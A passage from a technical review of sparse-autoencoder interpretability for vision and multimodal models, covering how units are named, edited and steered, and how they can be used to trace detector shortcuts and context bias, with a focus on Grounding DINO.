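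In CLIP, a text unit for "banana" had high bridge scores with image units for bananas on tables, in people's hands and cut into pieces. Bridge scores also depend on how strongly and how often the units activate, so a very active unit can have high scores with many units it has no specific connection to.

If an image vector is a sum of terms zᵢdᵢ and a caption vector is a sum of terms wⱼdⱼ, their dot product is the sum of zᵢwⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ) over all pairs of units. The bridge score is therefore the average amount that one pair of units adds to the match between an image and its caption, ignoring the SAE's error and bias terms.

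The bridge score therefore suits Grounding DINO well, because the detector scores classes with the same kind of dot product. A researcher could train SAEs on the query and text vectors and compute how much each query unit contributes to the "knife" score. A large contribution from a "hand" unit would be worth investigating. The split between image and text units may be less sharp than in CLIP, because Grounding DINO mixes image and text information before it forms its queries.

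### Units in models that answer in text

In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK SAE on the 25th layer of the language model in LLaVA-NeXT-8B. The SAE had 131,072 units, with 256 active per token. They trained it on about 779,000 examples from LLaVA's fine-tuning set. They used a larger LLaVA model to name units based on the five images that activated each one most, with inactive patches blacked out.

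Zhang and colleagues evaluated 5,000 units on about 46,700 images. To check where each unit was active, they gave its name to Grounding DINO, outlined what Grounding DINO found with a segmentation model, and measured the overlap with the unit's active patches. They also asked GPT-4o and people whether the names fitted.

| Kind of concept | Overlap (IoU) | Name fits, GPT-4o | Name fits, people |
|---|---|---|---|
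| Scene | 0.20 | 93% | 70% |
| Object | 0.19 | 84% | 85% |
| Part | 0.21 | 90% | 60% |
| Material | 0.39 | 100% | 95% |
| Texture | 0.21 | 85% | 80% |
| Colour | 0.10 | 92% | 60% |
| All | 0.20 | 89% | 75% |

Randomly chosen images gave an overlap of 0.005, so the names contain information about location. The human figures come from only 60 units, so differences between kinds of concept are uncertain. The overlap also depends on Grounding DINO's own errors. A detector that boxes every apple when prompted for a red one cannot reliably test a unit for red things, which may be one reason that colour scored lowest. The test would also be circular for units from Grounding DINO itself, because the same model would supply both the units and the boxes used to check them.

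In a smaller comparison of 100 units, with a separate SAE for each layer, the overlap was 0.30 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 25 and 0.40 at layer 32. Even layer 8 had recognisable visual concepts, presumably because the images had already passed through a complete encoder.

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how many of LLaVA's units concern images, text or both. They describe an SAE of the same size on layer 24 of the same model, probably the same layer counted from zero. For each of the first 5,000 units, a larger model suggested one name based on the images that activated the unit most and another based on the text that did. They classed a unit as multimodal if two text encoders both gave the names a similarity above 0.8. Otherwise they classed it as image or text, depending on which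 name fitted its examples better.

They counted 2,291 textual units, 470 visual units and 132 multimodal units, leaving 2,107 in none of these groups. The multimodal count depends heavily on the threshold. Of 249 units tested, 223 would qualify at 0.7 but only 23 at 0.9. The naming method may also make a unit's visual and textual names more alike, because the larger model was given the accompanying question and answer when it named images, and the accompanying image when it named text. The extra context improved the visual names. Measured with CLIP, 45% of these names were the best match for their own images, compared with 15% for the method of Zhang and colleagues.

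These proportions should not carry over to Grounding DINO, whose queries represent possible objects rather than words in an answer. They are more relevant to detectors that output boxes as text. In those models, an SAE might also learn units for coordinate tokens, a kind of unit neither LLaVA study examined.

### Which concepts recur, and how much language matters

Units for parts of objects appear in nearly all of these models, including units for noses, foreheads, wheels and wings, and Kim and colleagues also list hands. Grounding DINO is a poor test of whether such units can form without labels for parts, because its training data included some. But Kim and colleagues' classifier learned from labels for whole images, without boxes around parts, and still had units for wheels, whiskers and foreheads.

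Units for activities also recur. PatchSAE had a unit for hockey and skating, and the Kempner Institute's examples from CLIP include "man skateboarding" and "holding umbrella". Some of the agreement may come from the photographs rather than the models. More than 100 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, and COCO has many pictures of people playing sports, so units for animals and sports are likely to stand out in any model tested on these datasets.

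In the image encoders, units for colours and lines appear in earlier layers than units for parts and objects. Grounding DINO's layer 4 queries come long after its image encoder, so it makes sense that the named units there concern animals, legs and hands. The detector's image encoder is probably the better place to look for units for curves or colours.

Models do not seem to need language to learn most of these concepts. Kim and colleagues found similar categories in CLIP, which learned from captions, and in DINOv2, which did not. Even their image classifier had units for letters and numerals. Linking the written word "tooth" to pictures of teeth, as some PatchSAE units do, probably does require training on text.

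A good test for detectors would be to train SAEs on both Grounding DINO and DINO, its predecessor without text. If both SAEs had the same units for hands and legs, those concepts would not depend on language.

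## Does changing a concept change what the model outputs?

Changing a single unit sometimes changes the output to match the unit's concept. Researchers have seen this in the predicted classes of image encoders and in the wording of models that answer in text. Many other units have little effect, or an effect that does not fit the concept they are named after.

A unit can track a concept that the model never uses, so testing whether the unit affects the output requires editing it.

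### Editing one unit

Let h be an activation, z the unit's current value, z′ its new value and d its direction. The edited activation is:

h′ = h + (z′ − z) × d

Ablation is the case where z′ is zero. In steering, z′ can be any value the researcher chooses.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, get the same result in more steps. They reconstruct the activation with the SAE, record the reconstruction error, change the unit's value, reconstruct again, and add the error back. Without this error, the model's output could change even if every unit kept its original value.

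In the earlier training example, the activation was (3.2, 2.8, 1.2, 0.8), and unit 2 had a strength of 2 and the direction (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Ablating unit 2 adds −2 times this direction, or (−1, −1, 1, 1), which gives (2.2, 1.8, 2.2, 1.8). The longer method reconstructs (2, 2, 2, 2) from unit 1 alone, then adds back the error of (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2), which gives the same vector. Steering unit 2 from 2 to 5 instead adds (1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5) to the original activation, which gives (4.7, 4.3, −0.3, −0.7).

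The effect on the output depends on what the model does next. Suppose it takes the dot product with a vector for "dog", (1, 0, 0, −1). The ablation lowers the dog score from 2.4 to 0.4. If the vector for "cup" is (1, −1, 0, 0), the cup score stays at 0.4, because unit 2's direction is at right angles to the cup vector.

Many SAEs receive normalised activations, so the researcher must undo the scaling before applying an edit. If normalisation divided the activation vector by 20, the researcher must multiply the edit by 20.

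### From a blue jay to a nutcracker

Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs on ImageNet activations from layer 11 of 12 in both CLIP and DINOv2. They used the SAE units to form hypotheses about the two encoders, then tested some of those hypotheses with edits.

One CLIP unit responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 unit found was most active on lamps. Another CLIP unit responded to crashed cars and planes in both photographs and cartoons, and it also had no good match in DINOv2. The study concludes that learning from text gives CLIP more abstract concepts. This part of the study involves no edits. The lack of a single matching unit also does not show that DINOv2 lacks the information, since several units could share it. The two encoders learned from different images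 too, which could also explain the difference.

In the first edit, Stevens and colleagues used a photograph that CLIP classified as a blue jay. They selected patches on the wing, where the most active unit appeared to represent blue feathers. When they suppressed that unit, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

The second edit used DINOv2 with a linear layer trained to assign a class to each patch. Suppressing a "sand" unit on every patch of a beach photograph changed the predictions for the sandy areas to "earth, ground" or "water" and hardly changed those for the rest of the image. This is a better test of precision than the blue jay example because one picture shows both the intended effect and any side effects.

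Both results show that particular units can affect an output in the way their names suggest, but they are selected examples, so they do not show how often such edits work. The edits also came just before the encoder's last layer, which left the model little opportunity to recover the missing information.

### How many units have a clear effect?

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested 12,000 units at layer 11 of a CLIP encoder in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They set each unit to 150 on every patch and measured how the probabilities CLIP assigned to 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score is close to 1 if all the probability moves to one word, and close to 1/n if it spreads evenly over n words. About 11% of the units (1,322) scored above 0.1, and around 100 moved almost all the probability to one word.

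A similar proportion of the original neurons were steerable, but there are only 768 of them, compared with 49,152 SAE units. In a sample of a quarter of each, the SAE units could strongly promote about 550 of the 5,000 words, and the neurons about 50. The score does not measure whether the promoted words are related, so a unit that split the probability between "carrot" and "organization" would score fairly high.

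In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) also checked whether the effect of changing a unit matched the unit's name. They trained an SAE with 65,536 units on the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA. An automatic method named each unit after whichever of 1,197 concepts best matched its activations across many images. The closeness of the match was the unit's interpretability score.

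The steerability test adapted the method Pach and colleagues used to steer LLaVA. With one unit set to a high value, the model was given a white image and asked to describe it in one word. The score was the similarity between that word and the unit's name.

| | Steerability above average | Steerability below average |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability above average | 18.84% | 19.87% |
| Interpretability below average | 25.03% | 36.26% |

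About 38.7% of units were above average for interpretability, 43.9% for steerability, and 18.84% for both. If the two scores were unrelated, 17.0% of units would be above average on both, which is not much less than the observed share. The 18.84% partly reflects the choice of the average as the cut-off, so it isn't an absolute measure of how many units are useful.

A clear name is therefore a poor guide to a unit's effect, at least by these measures. Some of the mismatch may come from bad names. For example, a unit named "chocolate syrup" made LLaVA answer "cookie", but the unit may have had a consistent effect that its name didn't describe.

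Kulkarni and colleagues' remedy, CB-SAE, deletes the units with the lowest combined scores and keeps about 30,000. It then adds units for concepts that the user wants and the remaining units lack. It trains these new units using CLIP's estimates of how well each concept fits an image as labels. Kulkarni and colleagues report average relative gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across three models. The steerability figure looks slightly too high. They report a 14.0% steerability gain for the LLaVA variant that uses DINOv2, but the two scores in their table rose by only about 7% each. With that correction, the average steerability gain is about 12%.

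Most of the gain in the original LLaVA came from deleting units. Interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.238 among the remaining units, and adding the new units raised it only to 0.244. Steerability on the white image rose from 0.203 to 0.252 after the deletion, then fell to 0.250 with the new units. Removing the lowest scores always raises an average, so these figures are weak evidence about whether the new units are better. The new units help mainly by covering more concepts. The original SAE had no unit for 27% of the concepts on one list based on ImageNet and 45% of those on another.

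### Turning an edit back into an image

If editing a unit changes the label, the unit matters, but the change may not show what the unit represents. The unit behind the blue jay result could stand for the colour blue, or for a wing pattern that happens to be blue. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show an edit's effect with a decoder that turns an encoder's patch vectors back into an image. They edit only the patches that account for most of the unit's activation, run the encoder's last layer, and decode the result. The images that activated one unit most strongly showed birds with pale tails, so the unit might have represented the tail's colour, its position, or even flight. Raising the unit's activation turned the tail white in the decoded image.

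One experiment tested whether edited images help to explain 1,000 units. GPT-5.6 Terra received evidence about a unit and chose which of two similar images activated it more, so guessing would give 50%. For bird photographs and the encoder DINOv3, accuracy was 66.3% with only the strongest examples, 73.0% with weakly activating images added, and 74.8% with edited images added to both. Across four datasets and two encoders, adding the edited images improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Edited images therefore add some information, but weakly activating images add more and are much easier to obtain.

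Gu and colleagues also checked whether a unit's activation changed in the intended direction, apparently by passing the edited image through the encoder again. For patch units, it did so in only 64.4% of cases. When they steered a unit for the whole image through a combination of patch units, it did so in 87.0%. Some of the failures may come from the image decoder rather than the units.

A detector's edited queries already produce boxes and scores that a researcher can inspect. A decoder of this kind would be more useful for the detector's image encoder, where editing a patch doesn't directly produce an output.

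### Hallucinated objects and concept-based masks

Two other studies use SAE units in a task close to detection. *VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains one set of units for both image and text vectors, with a separate decoder for each. In one example, LLaVA described a kitchen with ovens and stoves but added a microwave and a refrigerator that were not there. The image activated units for ovens and stoves, while the generated text activated units for microwaves and refrigerators.

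To reduce such errors, they add a multiple of the image's unit activations to the text's, convert the result back to a vector, and blend it with the original text vector. Suppose an "oven" unit has a value of 2 for the image and 0.5 for the text, while a "microwave" unit has 0 and 1.5. With a multiple of 1, the oven unit rises to 2.5 and the microwave unit stays at 1.5, so the false concept is still present but weaker than the correct one.

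Shen and colleagues tested this on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present in an image. On its hardest set, where the questions are about absent objects that often accompany the ones shown, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 83.6%. They combined the edit with contrastive decoding, which chooses words by comparing two sets of predictions. An existing method that uses contrastive decoding without SAE units reached 81.1%, so the units may account for about 2.5 points of the gain. Because the edit changes many units at once, the result does not show that any particular concept caused the errors.

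They also added the similarity between image and text unit activations to CLIP's usual matching score, without editing anything. This raised average accuracy on a set of image classification tasks by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

*SegCompass* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds an SAE into a model that outlines objects described in text. The model writes out its reasoning, then a frozen SAE converts the vectors for the image, the instruction and the reasoning into units. Further layers turn the active units into heatmaps that guide the final masks. On ReasonSeg, a test with indirect descriptions, the version based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average IoU of 64.0%, compared with 63.6% for VisionReasoner, which uses the same base model.

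The image tokens with the strongest unit activations covered the target objects much better than random tokens, although the SAE never learned from masks. This shows where the units are active but not how much they affect the mask. The heatmaps also depend on vectors taken directly from the language model, so some information can bypass the SAE. Lu and colleagues' main ablations vary the training method, the image encoder and the rewards, but keep the SAE. A more direct test would be to set the units for "bowl" to zero and check whether the mask for the bowl disappears.

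### An experiment on Grounding DINO

BlueGlass's patcher can already make such edits, and Nandigramwar and colleagues list steering among its uses, but they report no edit to any unit.

The "animal" unit would be a good one to test first, because COCO has boxes for ten kinds of animal. The hypothesis is that ablating the unit after layer 4 lowers the scores for these ten classes and leaves the other 70 mostly unchanged. The detector has already chosen its 900 queries by then, so each edited query can be compared directly with the same query in the unaltered run, which is not possible after a change to the image.

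The researcher must decide which queries to edit. Ablation changes only queries on which the unit is active, since z is already zero for the rest. Editing only the query that produces a dog's box tests whether that query needs the unit. However, several queries may represent the same dog, and queries exchange information in every layer, so the others may supply what the edited query lost. Editing all the dog's queries would test for this. To steer the unit upwards, the researcher could edit queries on other objects, such as a sofa, and see whether their animal scores rise.

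Any large edit is likely to reduce accuracy somewhat, so the result should be compared with edits of about the same size to random units that are active on the same queries. Joseph and colleagues included random units when they ablated CLIP units linked to blond hair in a test of gender classification. In the best layers, ablating the blond-hair units raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1%, while ablating random units left it at 77.8%. The gain is small. The published percentages fit a group of 180 images, which would make it six more correct answers.

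Random directions are a second, weaker control. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.06, so an edit along a random direction changes the dot product with a given word by only about 6% as much as an equally large edit directly toward that word. If the animal unit has more effect than random directions but no more than other units, the test shows only that SAE units affect the output.

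Four measurements would cover most of what could change.

| Measurement | Comparison | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | Each query's dot product with each word, before and after | Shows effects too small to change the list of detections |
| Box shift | IoU between a query's old and new boxes | Shows whether the unit affects position or size |
| Missed objects | Labelled animals found before the edit but not after it | Shows the practical loss at a fixed score cut-off |
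| AP on other classes | AP for the 70 classes that are not animals | Shows general damage to the detector |

Average precision (AP) for the animal classes might not change even if the edit had a large effect. AP depends on the order of the scores within a class, so halving every dog score would leave it the same. But a user who ignores boxes below 0.5 would lose every dog that had scored between 0.5 and 1. Counting missed objects at a fixed cut-off would reveal this.

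Suppose the detector finds 2,000 animals, and ablating the animal unit makes it miss 300 of them. If ablating each of 100 comparable random units makes it miss only 10 to 60, and AP on the other classes barely changes when the animal unit is ablated, the detector probably uses that unit to recognise animals. If ablating a random unit also makes it miss about 300, the result is not evidence that the animal unit has a specific role.

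The box measurement could help determine whether the unit that Nandigramwar and colleagues labelled "Legs" represents legs or incomplete boxes. If it represents incomplete boxes, raising its activation on a box around a whole person might lower the score or make the detector enlarge the box. There is less reason to expect either effect if it represents legs. Only the last two decoder layers can still adjust the box after an edit at layer 4, so any shift may be small.

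### When the result is misleading

A strong edit can produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes. Joseph and colleagues suggest this is one reason that steering some units to their limit spreads probability over hundreds of unrelated words. Gu and colleagues saw something similar when they steered along a gradient, the direction calculated to raise a unit's response fastest. Beyond a fairly small strength, the decoded image collapsed and the unit's response weakened.

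The worked example shows one way this can happen. Unit 1 contributes a vector of length 4 to an activation of length 4.5. Steering unit 2 from 2 to 50 increases the activation's length to about 50. If the next layer rescales vectors to a standard length, as transformer layers commonly do, unit 1's contribution shrinks to less than a tenth of its former size. The model may then fail to recognise whatever unit 1 represents, even though the edit changed only unit 2.

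It is safer to keep z′ within the range the unit reaches on real images and to try several values. An effect that grows steadily as the edit gets larger is more convincing than one that appears only at an extreme value. Ablation can also create an unusual activation, for example if the "dog" unit is zero while units for fur and paws remain active. Replacing the unit's value with its average, or with its value on another real query, would help check whether setting it to zero caused the problem.

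A concept can affect the output even when ablating one of its units changes nothing. Suppose the dog score depends on the larger of two units, "dog" and "fur", and both have a value of 3. Ablating either one leaves the larger value at 3, but ablating both reduces it to zero. Tests of single units would miss this effect, so related units should also be ablated together. Part of the concept may also lie in the SAE's reconstruction error, which the edit deliberately leaves unchanged.

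Later layers can also compensate for the edit, since layers 5 and 6 of Grounding DINO attend to the image again. To measure this, a researcher could save what layers 5 and 6 add to each query in the unaltered run, then add those same amounts in the edited run. If the dog score falls by 2.0 with these additions fixed but by only 0.5 when the layers run normally, the later layers have made up for three quarters of the loss.

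## Can these concepts reveal that a detector relies on shortcuts?

An SAE unit can point to a possible shortcut, but only an experiment can show that the detector uses it. Nandigramwar and colleagues suspected a shortcut in Grounding DINO because one unit was strongly active on boxes containing hands, and the detector often predicted a knife or a phone for those boxes. Other studies confirm that detectors depend on an object's surroundings, but they mostly show detectors missing objects in unusual surroundings, not reporting objects that are absent.

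### Other explanations for the hand unit

The shortcut claim is that the unit responds to hands, that a hand makes the detector more likely to predict a phone where there is none, and that this effect happens through the unit. The published examples support only the first part, and they also fit several other explanations.

A real phone may be present but mostly hidden by fingers, in which case the detector is right.

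Alternatively, the unit may be active only because the box includes a hand. Any accurate box around a phone in use contains some fingers. A hand unit would be active on that box even if the later layers didn't use it and the detector recognised the phone by its screen.

The unit may also represent held objects instead of hands. It would then be active on a hand holding a knife or a phone, and all its strongest examples would contain hands. Or it may represent hands, and the detector may use them sensibly, since a dark rectangle is more likely to be a phone in someone's hand than on a shelf.

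The prompt could cause false detections even without a hand in the image. *ShelfOcc* (2025), which uses Grounding DINO to label objects for a 3D mapping system, reports that prompting with one class at a time often produced confident boxes for absent objects. Adding a background word such as "sky" to each prompt greatly reduced these errors, because boxes with no real object could be labeled as background and discarded. A researcher who prompted with only "cell phone" might therefore get false phone detections on empty tables as well as empty hands.

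### A test with four versions of each scene

A researcher could distinguish between most of these explanations by photographing each scene four times: with a hand and a phone, with only a hand, with only a phone, and with neither. The researcher would know whether a phone was there, so hidden phones could not confuse the result. Taking new photographs would also avoid the traces that image editing can leave.

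The counts below are invented. They show in how many of 200 scenes the detector predicts a phone with a score above 0.5.

| | Phone present | Phone absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hand present | 180 | 60 |
| Hand absent | 150 | 4 |

If adding an empty hand to scenes without a phone raised the rate of false phone detections from 2% to 30%, that would support the claim that hands cause them. If the detector still found 75% of phones shown without a hand, it would also be recognising phones by their appearance.

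If the detector instead predicted a phone on only 5 of the empty hands, the hand would be useful context, because it would help the detector find real phones without causing many false detections. If the detector predicted a phone in 58 scenes with neither a hand nor a phone, those false detections would more likely come from the prompt or the score cut-off than from the hand.

The same photographs would help identify what the unit represents. A hand unit should be active whenever a hand is present, and a phone unit whenever a phone is present. A unit for held objects should be active on a hand holding a phone but not on an empty hand. It should also be active on a hand holding a banana, but testing this would require more photographs.

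These comparisons test the effect of the hand but not the role of the unit. To test the unit's role, the researcher would ablate it and rerun the detector on the same photographs. Suppose false phone detections on empty hands drop from 60 to 20, correct detections of held phones drop from 180 to 170, and ablating comparable random units changes little. Much of the hand's effect would then depend on the unit. If the false detections stayed at 60, hands would still cause errors, but not through this unit alone.

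### Workers and excavators

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* used a similar design to explain false alarms in two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. The models had to judge whether an excavator could strike a worker. A false alarm could mean that the model did not recognise the worker or machine, that it did not represent the distance between them, or that it had this information but relied too much on the two appearing together.

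The study used 355 pairs of scenes that differed in whether the worker stood near the excavator or far from it. Probes could distinguish near from far using the models' activations, scoring 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Qwen gave the nearer worker a higher hazard score in 79% of pairs, and InternVL did so in 73%. But Qwen labelled 74% of the far scenes hazardous, and InternVL labelled all of them hazardous.

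Removing the worker from the image reduced Qwen's rate of hazard answers to 11%. In the two models, the worker's presence affected the score 2.4 and 3.2 times as much as the worker's distance did. In the invented phone example, adding a hand to a scene with neither a hand nor a phone produces 56 more phone predictions, while adding a phone produces 146 more, so the hand has about 0.4 times the phone's effect.

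The worker experiment is causal evidence about the image because it changed the worker. It did not identify an internal part of the model that could be switched off to remove the bias. Intervening on attention heads and neurons failed to remove it, as did steering activations. Making the decision depend on the model's own representation of distance worked better, raising the share of safe scenes that Qwen labelled safe from 36% to 58% at the same rate of detecting real hazards.

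### Relevance maps and the context score

Researchers traced detections to background concepts before they applied SAEs to detectors. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) studied two detectors with fixed class lists, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, and two segmentation networks. It treated each convolutional channel, the map of activations from one learned filter, as a concept.

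Their method starts from the class score of one predicted box and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, layer by layer, back to the pixels. The amount that neuron i receives from neuron j in the next layer is:

relevance passed to i = (i's contribution to j / all contributions to j) × relevance of j

If j has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. Keeping only the relevance that passes through one channel gives a map of where that channel's concept mattered for that box.

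The context score measures how much of this map lies outside the object:

context score = average of (positive relevance outside the box / all positive relevance)

A score of 0.9 for a dog channel in frisbee detections would mean that 90% of the channel's positive relevance came from outside the frisbee's box. Dreyer and colleagues calculated the score separately for each class, because one channel can have different uses. For example, a channel for wavy textures responded to blankets on beds, feathers on birds, and water around boats.

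To check the score, they altered the backgrounds and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. The score correlated with this change at 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. Scores based on activations instead of relevance exaggerated the role of context. For instance, a channel for giraffe skin was active on every giraffe in the picture, including those outside the box under study. Activation on a hand is likewise weak evidence that a detector used the hand for a particular prediction.

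Dreyer and colleagues then tested some of the connections they found. YOLOv6 relied on dog concepts to detect a frisbee, and it missed the frisbee after they painted the dog out of the image. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee's raw class score by about 6% when a dog was present and had no significant effect when there was no dog. Both results are causal evidence that the detector used the dog. But the missed frisbee is a single example, and a 6% drop in score would often not prevent a detection.

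Ablating person concepts affected surfboard detections more than ablating surfboard concepts affected person detections. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. People are therefore a more useful cue for detecting surfboards than surfboards are for detecting people.

The context score can't test the hand claim in its current form, because it counts only relevance outside the box, and fingers around a phone are mostly inside it. A detector could rely entirely on fingers and still have a low context score. Replacing the box with the phone's outline, which COCO provides for labelled phones, would separate relevance on the phone from relevance on the fingers.

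### What happens when the background changes?

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) measured how much detectors depend on context by changing the surroundings of COCO objects but not the objects themselves. It tested Faster R-CNN, YOLO26M, Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE, all of which use fixed class lists.

In the main experiment, they cut objects out of 1,079 single-object photographs and pasted each onto 30 backgrounds with no other detectable objects. They chose backgrounds by how often each kind of scene contains that object, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

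NPMI = log[p(object, scene) / (p(object) × p(scene))] / −log p(object, scene)

Here p(object, scene) is the share of photographs that show both. NPMI ranges from −1, when the two never occur together, to 1, when they always do, and is 0 when they occur together as often as expected by chance. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show kitchens, 40 show toasters, and 20 show both. The pair then occurs 10 times as often as expected by chance and has an NPMI of 0.59.

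The new backgrounds made all five detectors miss more objects. The increase ranged from 90% for Deformable DETR to 227% for Faster R-CNN. Total predictions fell by 31% to 44%, and false detections fell by 33% to 61%. Some of the drop in false detections is expected because the new backgrounds contained fewer things to mistake for an object.

A detector can miss an object because it produced no suitable box or because it gave a suitable box too low a score. To separate these cases, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted an object as having a candidate if any predicted box, even one with a score as low as 0.01, had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object. They compared scores only for objects that had a candidate both before and after the change. The table shows averages for one object per image, in a version of the test that included images with several objects.

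| NPMI of object and background | Change in objects with a candidate | Change in candidate score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Most of the damage came from lost candidates, so lowering the score cut-off would recover only some of the missed objects. The detectors did best when the object and scene appeared together about as often as chance predicts, and somewhat worse when they were strongly associated. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a familiar scene also creates expectations about lighting, size and position, which a pasted object may not meet.

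Pasting itself probably causes some of the errors. When the researchers ordered backgrounds by how similarly the words were spelled, which is unrelated to the images, missed objects still rose by 40% to 126%. The overall pattern was the same with five ways of blending the object into its background, and a weaker version of the pattern appeared in unedited COCO photographs. There, compared with the middle fifth of object-scene pairs, AP was 23% to 35% lower for the least compatible fifth and 6% to 14% lower for the most compatible fifth. Pasting therefore can't be the whole explanation, but objects in unusual scenes may also be smaller or partly hidden.

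In the phone example, ContextShift corresponds to removing the hand and checking whether the detector still finds the phone. Testing the shortcut claim requires the opposite, showing a hand without a phone and checking whether the detector reports one. A detector could do badly on one test and well on the other.

### Unusual companions and positions

The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared images of objects with typical companions, such as a dog with a frisbee, to images of objects with unusual ones. The study used NPMI between pairs of objects to decide which companions were typical. Models from five families, including open-vocabulary detectors, scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower when the companions were unusual. More training data did not narrow the gap, and larger models narrowed it but did not close it.

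*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) painted objects into photographs of roads and found that Grounding DINO's missed detections depended more on where an object was than on what it was. The areas where it missed more objects changed with the prompt. Moving an object also changes what is immediately behind it, so position may not be the only cause.

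Training can reduce the dependence on context. Gairola and colleagues added objects to training images next to other objects they rarely appear with, which reduced the gap by up to 1.6 points on COCO photographs without lowering overall accuracy. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M with about 11,000 extra images whose objects or backgrounds they had altered, and the detector missed 9% to 22% fewer objects in ordinary photographs. They also report better AP, but their AP and missed objects per image add up to exactly 1 for every model, so these are probably not independent improvements. The number of predictions also rose by 22% to 36%, and without a count of false detections, we can't tell how much the detector improved overall.

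### Tracing errors to SAE units

Three studies have used SAE units to investigate errors or bias in other vision models. They differ in whether they changed the concept or only observed it.

*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding the visual concepts behind an answer from LLaVA-NeXT-8B. The tool trains an SAE on the model's CLIP image encoder and ranks the SAE's units by how strongly they activate on the image patches that each word of the text attends to. The paper presents three cases, each with one image.

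In one case, LLaVA was asked whether a cup was on a surface or a hand and wrongly chose the surface. Units for gloves were active, and the answer became correct when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten". Lim and colleagues suggest that the model had not connected gloves with the word "hand". They changed only the question, so the link between the glove units and the error is a correlation. The new wording may also have hinted at the answer. Asking the reworded question about a cup on a table would test this.

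Another image showed an elderly person standing with a walker, but LLaVA answered that the person was sitting. Units for sitting and wheelchairs were active, and removing them changed the answer to "standing". This is evidence that the units affected the answer, and it is the closest of the three cases to the hand claim. But the question had only two possible answers, and it took two rounds of removing units to change the response. Lim and colleagues report no comparison with removing random units, which might also have changed the answer.

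The last case used a drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit. LLaVA described a duck until Lim and colleagues suppressed the duck units and strengthened the rabbit units. The edit did not correct an error, since "duck" was a valid answer. Because they changed both groups of units at once, the result also does not show which change mattered.

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied GTRS, a model that chooses a car's path by scoring many possible paths. Separate outputs predict collisions, progress, obedience to traffic lights, and other qualities. They trained SAEs on the vectors that feed these outputs. One unit was active when there was a car ahead, and replacing its value with its average changed the traffic-light score, so the unit has a causal effect on that score.

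Motzkus and Bernhard interpret this effect as a learned correlation, because cars often stop in front of one another at traffic lights. They did not test whether this correlation causes mistakes, which would require scenes with a stopped car but no traffic light, and scenes with a red light but no car.

They also set three other units to zero because they influenced several outputs. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original model without an SAE. The car stayed on the drivable area more often but made less progress, and the traffic-light score hardly changed. The three units clearly affect how the model drives, but the study does not identify what they represent, so it does not trace the poor driving to a concept. Some of the gain may come from disturbing the model in general, since inserting a larger SAE without zeroing any units raised the score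 to 0.552.

*ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE trained on CLIP to look for possible shortcuts in datasets. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of photographs labelled as leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater. The method finds such associations without labels for beaches or water.

For each class, it separates concepts that help to identify the object from concepts that only accompany it. It does this by covering the part of the image where a unit is active, then keeping only that part, and measuring how well CLIP matches the result to the class name:

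alignment = ½ × (match for whole image / match without concept + match for concept alone / match for whole image)

Suppose the whole image matches "sea turtle" with a score of 0.30. If the score is 0.20 with the shell covered and 0.27 with only the shell visible, the shell's alignment is 1.2. If the score is 0.29 with the beach covered and 0.15 with only the beach visible, the beach's alignment is about 0.77. ConceptScope treats concepts with unusually high alignment as part of the object and the rest as context. It labels a context concept as a bias if the concept's average activation for the class is unusually high.

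On NICO++, a dataset with known associations between objects and backgrounds, 73% to 74% of the top images that ConceptScope retrieved for a bias showed that bias, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. In COCO, ConceptScope linked cats to indoor scenes, dogs to couches, and birds to feeders and trees.

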